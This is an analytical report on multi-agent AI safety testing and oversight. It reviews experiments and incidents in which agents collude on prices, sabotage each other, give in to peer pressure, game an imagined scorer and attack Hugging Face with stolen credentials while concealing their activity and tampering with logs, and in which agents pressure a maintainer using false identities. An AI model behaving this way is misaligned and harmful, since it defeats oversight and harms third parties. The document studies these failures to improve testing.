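When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they used it to agree on minimum prices by the third round. One had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone doesn't show collusion, and the explicit agreements are much better evidence. Sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price under fierce competition, and Anthropic doesn't say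 how far above cost these prices were.

Testing a single seller agent couldn't reveal collusion, because the agent would have nobody to collude with. A tester could pair it with a program that charges fixed prices, but the program couldn't make an agreement.

In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. It did not tell any copy about the other two. It ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. The agents soon wrote as if the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own malicious code as another agent's.

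With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those an agent first locked the others out and later let them back in. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the three languages, after which the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

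Anthropic says the test was inspired by something it had seen in real use, so the situation isn't far-fetched. But the agents could revoke each other's access only because they had administrators' powers over the shared machine. An employer that withheld those powers would have prevented many of the worst actions, whichever model it used. The experiment therefore supports limiting agents' permissions as well as testing agents together.

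### What the other agents are doing

An agent can also break a rule because others appear to be breaking it. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at Check Point, the security company where its author, Laurmaa, is a research engineer. An agent on a finance team had to write a report, but the file it needed was in a folder it had been instructed not to open. It could follow the rule only by reporting that it was stuck. Before each step, it read messages from ten teammates. Only the tested agent ran on a model, and Check Point's researchers wrote the teammates' messages.

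Arguments for opening the folder backfired, lowering the rate of rule-breaking from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Teammates' examples were much more effective. In the main experiment, teammates first promised to follow the rule, then reported, without giving reasons, that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs when no teammate did this, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

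Check Point sells software that controls what agents may do, and the article ends by recommending it. The researchers also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so the 44% doesn't measure how often agents break rules at work. The rise to 98% is harder to dismiss because the runs differed only in how many teammates changed their minds, but it comes from one model in one situation.

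In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, the agent never cited a teammate as the reason, so an investigator who read only its explanations would have missed the teammates' influence.

This result weakens the case for joint tests in one respect, because Check Point measured a group effect with one live agent and a script, which any developer could do without a rival's cooperation. Anthropic similarly tested gullibility by giving an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the scout lied, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. But a script doesn't react to what the agent does, so it can't reproduce a spiral like the booksellers'.

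Bad behaviour can also spread through live groups of agents. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. Some found ways to cheat, and the practice suddenly spread to others. Other agents tried to stop them but lacked the tools. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agents also teamed up to get around safety restrictions in eight simulations by the company Emergence AI.

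The choice of model can matter as much as the group an agent interacts with. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the research company AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents offered the solution if they handed over the token and ran an unknown script. The coding agents gave up the token in 15% of these trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary forum. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaking.

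### One developer's agents, or several

The table sets out how much each of the main experiments can support.

| Experiment | Comparison | Developers in one group | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws (Anthropic) | Independent agents, with a smaller budget and search area | One | Real open-source software |
| Fantasy game (Anthropic) | None with a single agent | One | Real tools, invented project |
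| Scattered facts (Anthropic) | One agent with all the facts | One | Invented business decisions |
| Pricing (Anthropic) | Groups with and without private messages | One | Simplified market |
| Clashing instructions (Anthropic) | Different models, no single agent | One | Real tools, staged conflict |
| AI organisations (Shen and colleagues) | One agent on the same task | One | Simulated firms, some real data |
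| Shared resources (Paliskara and colleagues) | One agent serving everyone | One in the main results | Simulated everyday work |
| Expert teams (Pappu and colleagues) | Best member alone | One or two | Puzzles and exam questions |
| Driving (Hammond and colleagues) | Pairs without special training | One, with two kinds of training | Simulated road |
| Peer influence (Check Point) | Same agent, no changes of mind | One live agent and a script | Staged office task |

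Results that compare groups of agents from the same developer with single agents show that safe agents don't always make a safe group. But we can't infer from them how often such groups fail in ordinary use, because the researchers mostly chose tasks that would expose a weakness, and the failure rates changed sharply with a newer model or a few extra instructions.

The evidence on groups that mix different companies' models is much more limited. Pappu and colleagues combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but their agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain from each other's losses. AI Village, where agents from several developers searched for an imaginary contact list, shows that errors can pass between companies' models. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether mixing models made things worse.

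Mixing agents with different training could make some failures less likely, because their choices might vary more. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work exactly the same name. In another test, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects real groups of agents to vary more than the groups it tested, though still less than groups of people.

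Other failures could become more common. The driving models, which came from one developer, clashed because they had learned different conventions, and models from two developers could differ in the same way by accident. Paliskara and colleagues' results also suggest that if an Opus 5 agent, which never cancelled anyone's job, shared a budget with an agent that cancelled jobs several times a night, the Opus 5 agent's user might lose out every time. The separate results for the two models can't show whether this would happen, because each agent ran only alongside copies of itself.

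Paliskara and colleagues had access to models from three developers, so they could test teams of mixed models without waiting for rival developers to cooperate. But this would be expensive. One pass through 74 of their scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and they normally ran each scenario 20 times. Testing all ten possible pairs of five models that many times would take about 680 billion tokens, and changing an instruction or adding a new model would require more runs.

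## What the Hugging Face attack shows about who can see a failure spread

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation. Unlike the experiments on price-fixing and shared budgets, the attack was not staged, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. This makes it unusually good evidence on who can notice such a failure and who can stop it, although every attacking agent came from one developer.

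### An exam with impossible questions

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag, and the instructions rule out any other method. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment without direct internet access. It turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to find out what the models could do without them.

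Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 (22%) that no model has solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks kept looking for another way to pass, some for days. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198 unsolved tasks.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the store. Late on July 8 it left a request for help there, which others found and answered. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages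 and files on this improvised message board. They had also set up personal mailboxes, assigned each other work, and developed a custom of announcing risky actions so that others could veto them.

The agents spent most of this effort trying to pass impossible tasks. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI was running no such check, so an agent could have passed by handing in its flag.

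### How many joined, and why

On July 10 one agent found the login credentials of some Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private data. When this news arrived, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack, and the share quickly rose to over 90%. By early on July 12, agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems.

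The agents copied some internal data and four private code repositories. The damage to customers was small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test.

Wijk and colleagues report two participation rates, which differ because they cover different groups of agents. About 700 of all 1,200 agents took part in the attack (58%), as did over 90% of the 533 active agents, meaning those that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started. At least 480 of the attackers therefore came from the active group, and at most about 220 from the other 670 or so. The 1,200 includes agents that could not have joined because their runs ended before the attack, so the higher percentage is a better guide to how readily an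 agent joined when it could. Both figures include agents that took part only briefly.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators examined the reasoning of 100 that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Nearly all (97) showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An AI model sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

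Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That fits the peer influence in Check Point's experiment, although the agent there never cited its teammates. A few agents showed restraint. One decided the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea.

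None of these agents told a human. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. In some of these, the agent reasoned that reporting wasn't its job or that it had no way to report. So a company could not have relied on its agents to warn it.

Testing agents one at a time would have exposed part of the problem. On May 8, a single agent in training had already tried to get around its network restrictions when it couldn't complete a task. But an agent tested alone could not have received stolen credentials from other agents or joined a group of them. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, though they ran no comparison to confirm this.

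### Who knew what, and when

The table combines OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the outside investigators' findings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave each other notes and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this around May 26 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | OpenAI's on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, and let the test continue |
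| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents crashes the software store, and OpenAI rebuilds it | Security staff discover that agents had gained control of the store, but the leaders of incident response don't recognise the importance of the message board |
| July 7–8 | Tests resume, and agents start new message boards | OpenAI's leaders are still unaware of the problem |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access on July 13 |
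| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | It knows that AI agents were responsible, but not whose |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | OpenAI has not connected the attack with its tests |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI knows that agents have been misbehaving inside its own systems |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both learn that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers |
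| July 21 | OpenAI makes a public statement | The public learns who was responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public learns of the earlier warnings and the scale of the coordination |

Sources disagree on two dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on July 16, but OpenAI's later and more detailed report gives July 17. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's forensic report, dates the attack from July 9, two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in. The two companies may be counting from different events, since on July 9 the agents took over someone else's rented cloud environment, which they later used to launch the attack.

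### What a coordinator would have changed

OpenAI had the best chance of preventing the attack. Its staff had found the message board two weeks before the break-in, and it controlled every agent involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has now installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but it's plausible because the agents openly discussed their cheating in their reasoning.

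This favours holding companies responsible. No outside body could have known as much as OpenAI did on June 27, or stopped the test as easily. A joint test would have added little, because OpenAI's own training runs had already produced a message board in May. The company lacked a strong enough reason to stop a test when its agents behaved strangely, and the prospect of paying for the damage might have given it one.

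It is less clear that the law would make OpenAI pay. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. One obstacle is that the Act mostly punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. A civil claim for carelessness wouldn't require proof of intent, but the victim would still have to know whom to sue.

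Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face found out on July 20, a week after it shut the attackers out, when OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. It had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. Like the two booksellers, each company held part of the evidence, and they had been in touch three days earlier without connecting what they had.

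Pooled reporting could have linked the two companies' evidence sooner. If OpenAI had reported the trouble of July 5, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion as soon as it detected it, a coordinator with both reports would have seen that agents had escaped from an ExploitGym test and that an AI attacker was collecting ExploitGym material from Hugging Face. The coordinator might have made the link around July 13, if Hugging Face already understood what the attacker was after. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before July 19, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own computing systems. This assumes that both companies would have reported promptly, which they might not do unless the law required it.

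The power to direct a response would have been of little use during the attack, because a coordinator wouldn't have known which company to direct. It would also have had very little time. The first agent got data out of Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and by 16:00 most of the traffic on the message board was about the attack. Only automatic controls could reliably have acted that fast. The attack then lost momentum, partly by chance. At about 01:30 on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important organisers. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why.

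Companies didn't need a coordinator when they knew whom to contact. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software that runs the internal store, about a flaw that agents had exploited, and the two companies later tested fixes together. A coordinator is more useful in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim can't identify the other party.

### What the investigators could see

People from private organisations conducted the only published outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They had no right to enter OpenAI, but the company invited them. They spent six days there over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

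OpenAI chose the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour, including one added at OpenAI's request. None covered how well OpenAI had responded. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue on June 27. That reason is among the most important facts for deciding whether companies can be left to police themselves.

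Within those limits, the investigators' access improved because they kept checking what they had. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. When they tried to trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. The investigators had asked for fuller data on August 3 but offered to publish sooner with the gaps clearly described, and OpenAI had chosen earlier publication. After the 30% result, it invited them back and supplied a much larger set, which let them trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent or its script.

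OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators also worried that a harsh process would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

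No investigator, public or private, could have read all the evidence. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, reading all 1,300 at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved. The model made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

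Agents had also tampered with entries in at least 96 transcripts, though all the tampering the investigators found was small in scale and easy to spot. A coordinator that relied on companies' logs would need a way to check them against records the agents couldn't access.

The inquiry is good evidence that private evaluators can investigate such incidents, and OpenAI used their findings in its own report. It also shows how much they depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

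### Agents from a single developer

About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack therefore can't show how agents from rival developers would behave together, and there are reasons to expect them to behave differently. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an approved tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. The agents also understood each other's cryptic messages almost immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

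The agents also had a common aim, since a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. An insurer's agent and a garage's agent arguing over a bill have much less reason to share what they find. But Wijk and colleagues note reports that agents from companies other than OpenAI have improvised message boards too. It is still unknown whether agents from two developers would use the same board or trust what they read there.

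The attack is also a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would break into systems outside their task. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the models' tendency to do so fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

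## Can agents from rival developers be tested together?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could have found the problem by itself. To find failures between rivals' agents, someone has to run two companies' agents in the same environment and observe how they interact. No government appears to have published such a test, although the method and most of the arithmetic are fairly clear.

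### How a joint test would work

If the insurer's agent and the garage's agent that argue over a repair bill run on different developers' models, one from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI, the tester needs access to both. If the models are on sale, the tester can buy ordinary access and send requests to each developer's servers, so neither company hands over its model. Testing unreleased models requires an agreement like those that developers have signed with CAISI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. A joint test needs both models at the same time, and neither developer can change its model until the test ends.

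Joint testing could be hard to arrange before a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. If two rivals each give a tester a few days just before their own launches, the tester may never have both models at once.

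The tester must also choose the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tested several developers' models in one shared harness and some of them in their own developers' products. A shared harness makes it easier to trace differences in results to the models. But customers use the products, whose harnesses may contain extra safeguards, so a joint test should probably start with the products and use the shared harness to look for the causes of any differences.

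A sealed environment comes next, which here would hold a copy of a claims system, some invoices and a channel between the two agents. The models can run anywhere, but every action they take has to go to a simulated system that the tester controls. An agent that needs the price of a bumper can search stored pages. OpenAI built an "offline world" of this kind for training its own agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

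The tester then gives each agent a role and a goal. The insurer's agent might be allowed to pay up to $1,200, while the garage's agent could accept no less than $1,000. In some runs the tester would raise the garage's minimum to $1,300, so that no deal is possible, and see what the agents do. The tester would also swap the models between the two roles. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, reports which model in each pair directs the work and which one operates the screen.

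After each run, the tester has to reset every file, account and message, or one run may affect the next. The tester then scores the whole sequence of actions, because the garage's agent may have reached an acceptable final bill of $1,100 by inventing a mechanic's report. Reading thousands of these records is slow. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

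After testing, the tester can give each developer only its own agent's results and publish only totals, but a total can still reveal one developer's results. If two developers take part and the tester publishes the total number of faults, each can subtract its own count to learn its rival's. This is much harder with six developers, unless five of them share their counts.

### How many runs it takes

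If six developers have two models each, the twelve models make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. In six of those pairs, both models come from the same developer, which leaves 60 pairs of models from different developers.

The number of runs for each pair depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. If a pair fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs the smallest *n* for which

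0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

and that is 2,995. After about 3,000 clean runs, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, in the sense that a pair at or above that rate would have produced such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs per pair | Runs for 60 pairs |
|---|---|---|
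| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1,740 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 17,940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 179,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,797,360 |

Testing 60 pairs at the 1-in-1,000 level therefore takes about 180,000 runs for a single scenario. If each run takes an hour, a laboratory that can do 1,000 at once would need seven and a half days, working around the clock. The amount of computing is harder to estimate. The teams of Opus 5 agents in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments used about 46 million tokens per run on average, and 180,000 runs of that size would use more than 8 trillion. A pair should need less, because those teams often had more than two members.

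The number of runs could be higher. If it matters which model represents the insurer, there are 120 arrangements to test, which would take 360,000 runs. Testing groups of three would take 660,000 runs, because twelve models make 220 such groups and each includes models from at least two developers.

The 95% also applies to each pair separately. If all 60 pairs failed on average once in 1,000 runs, about three would still complete 3,000 runs without a failure. To limit the chance of any pair passing this way to 5%, the tester would need about 7,100 runs without a failure for each pair, or about 425,000 in total.

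The formula assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If the scorer catches only three-quarters of them, a pair needs about 4,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. False alarms also add work. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would produce 1,800 false alarms in 180,000 runs, and checking them at half an hour each would take a person 900 hours.

Two other assumptions matter more. One is that the runs are independent, so a failure in one doesn't make another more likely. The other is that they resemble the situations the tester wants to know about. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that, for evaluations in general, the statistics support predictions about tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far a result carries over to other tasks. A tester who has run three thousand ordinary disputes over a bumper still knows little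 about what happens when somebody hides a malicious instruction in the invoice.

### Looking where failures are likely

The tester would not have to repeat the full test for every new model. If one developer replaces one of its two models, only the ten pairs that combine the new model with a rival's need testing, which would take about 30,000 runs. The tester could also skip pairs that rarely interact in practice.

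Sampling by risk could save far more runs. Suppose the insurer's and garage's agents misbehave only when they reach a deadlock, which happens in 1 of every 50 negotiations. If they fail in 1 of every 1,000 negotiations overall, they fail in 1 of every 20 deadlocks. If the tester starts every run at a deadlock, 59 runs without a failure are enough, because the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Testing all 60 pairs this way would take 3,540 runs.

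This depends on knowing how common deadlocks are. If they really occur in 1 of every 10 negotiations, the same 59 clean runs rule out only an overall failure rate of 1 in 200 or higher. The method also misses failures that start while a deal is still possible, so the tester would have to run some ordinary negotiations too. Still, deadlocks are worth testing, since the attack on Hugging Face began with agents stuck on impossible tasks.

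Testers can also have a model look for weak spots. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 250 scenarios for each of four agents in a simulated world of 30 online services and 914 tools, using the results of earlier attempts to guide the search. Each agent was tested alone, but the same approach could work on a pair. Because the search is designed to find harmful scenarios, the share that end in harm doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The search is an efficient way to choose scenarios for the 3,000 runs.

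### What governments and companies have tried

The closest thing to a public joint test is the exercise on AI agents that the international network of AI safety institutes published in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes tested agents on 156 tasks, mostly from existing public tests, in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that hid a risk, such as posting some tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so nothing reached the outside world.

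The institutes tested two models under the names Model A and Model B. Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages and Model B about 23%. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't operate its tools, so not every failure was harmful. The models did slightly better in English overall (about 40%), but Model B alone did not. With 156 tasks per language and one run of each, a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little.

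The scoring may be the most useful part of the study for anyone planning a joint test. Two other models judged the agents' records, and people then checked them. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Scorers this unreliable would make the results of a search for 1-in-1,000 failures meaningless.

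AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two models in its cybersecurity strand ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. One model also got worse as testers raised the setting that makes its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Either problem could start an argument between rival developers, since one whose agent did badly would have good reason to blame the machines or the settings.

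The study aimed to improve methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), and it was worthwhile for that purpose. But each agent worked alone with its simulated tools, so Model A and Model B never interacted. The fraud and leakage strand also totalled about 2,800 runs (156 tasks, nine languages and two models), fewer than a single pair would need at the 1-in-1,000 level.

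In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing with data that different organisations hold. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the goal as rigorous tests of AI systems whose models, data or test questions must stay confidential. In a joint test, such software might let the tester count how often an agent's private reasoning mentions deceiving the other side, while the reasoning stays on the developer's computers. The announcement contains no results. Somebody investigating a strange failure would also usually need to read what happened, not just see a count.

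Private efforts have gone a little further. Euronews (2026) describes a simulation of AI societies, one of which mixed agents from several developers. Claude agents were peaceful in a society of their own but took part in crime in the mixed one, which recorded 352 crimes. Mixing seems to have made the Claude agents behave worse, though the mixed society was less extreme than most of the others. There was only one mixed society, so these differences could be due to chance. The simulation does show that an outsider can run rivals' released models together.

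Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports that in September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Each company would look for weaknesses in the other's model, which wouldn't require their agents to interact. Neither would keep data from the tests. This would protect secrets, but if someone later found a fault in the test set-up, there might be no records to show which results it had distorted.

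### The British tests of July 2026

A test of AI agents can go badly wrong. From July 25 to 28, 2026, some agents in a UK AISI cyber evaluation left their assigned task and began targeting real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks, in which an agent has to break in and find something such as a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

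One run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the out-of-bounds actions. The other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

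AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. It wanted to find out what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, and it had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Willison thought the result entirely unsurprising under those conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

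Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that OpenAI described its agents as having violated rules on internet access. Nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone, however, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary. In a joint test, each developer would like the other's agent to be blamed, so the tester should write down the rules before the test begins.

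In this incident, one agent left messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI had meant to test agents one at a time but had accidentally created a small group. Its runs were not independent, so the 21% is a poor estimate of how often a single Mythos 5 agent would do this with no leftovers to find.

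The episode both supports and weakens the case for the coordinator proposal. A public evaluator caught the behaviour with its own security monitoring, stopped the runs within an hour and published what had happened. But it had exposed outsiders to the agents for about three days before it noticed, and it noticed because the agents used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that attacked strangers over an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

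Private testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems through outside firms' test environments, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. One testing firm, Irregular, traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same flaw in one scenario. The danger would be greater for a central coordinator, because a single mistake in its test environment could release several developers' agents at once.

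UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests while they run and changed how it designs them, and by October 1 it could resume most of its evaluation work. These changes look possible for a joint laboratory, but they add to its cost.

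### What a test can predict

Testing agents in a sealed environment protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a "realism gap" in many safety tests, which use simpler or more uniform tools and permissions than real deployments. Interactions between agents widen this gap. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that going from one model to several agents adds many more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". On the open internet, an agent may also meet other agents that no laboratory knows about.

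Agents can also notice that they are being tested. In the international exercise, an agent agreed to invent a false identity for a government application and added that such simulations called for responsible use. Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases like this for Model A in English and five for Model B. Those models mentioned the test, but a more capable model might notice one without saying so. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how they behave when they believe nobody is watching.

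A laboratory test of 3,000 runs without a failure can't establish that two agents will fail less than once in 1,000 real encounters. Even a perfectly realistic test of that size would probably miss very rare failures. The three breaches in Anthropic's records amount to about 1 in 47,000 runs, and 3,000 runs would have only a 6% chance of including a failure that rare.

A failure in a joint test is more informative than a pass, because it proves that the failure can happen. A joint test can also rank risks even if the rates it measures are wrong. Suppose one pair of agents colludes in 40 of 1,000 runs and another pair in 2. Even if both rates are ten times lower in real use, the first pair still deserves attention first. The ranking becomes unreliable if one model is much better than another at recognizing a test, since that model may behave well only when tested. Testers could check whether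 an agent's reasoning mentions a test, though an agent might notice the test without writing that down.

Monitoring can cover some of what a test misses. Suppose two companies' agents deal with each other a million times a year. A test with no failures would not rule out a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000, which could mean almost 1,000 failures a year. Nobody can read a million records closely, but a joint test might show that most failures start with a deadlock or a forged document, which a monitor can look for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar combination for the company's own models. It reports that OpenAI no longer relies on sealed environments alone and monitors its most advanced models in most settings, inside and outside the company. But that monitoring covers only OpenAI's side of a conversation, so it could miss a document forged by a rival's agent.

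## Can a government body be neutral and capable enough?

A laboratory that tests rivals' agents together needs skilled staff, money for thousands of runs, and the freedom to report what it finds. The US centre that would be the natural host had the staff in 2026, but it had little money and stopped publishing its results. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, had more money and published results, but it has no more formal protection from politicians than the US centre does.

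### From safety institute to CAISSI

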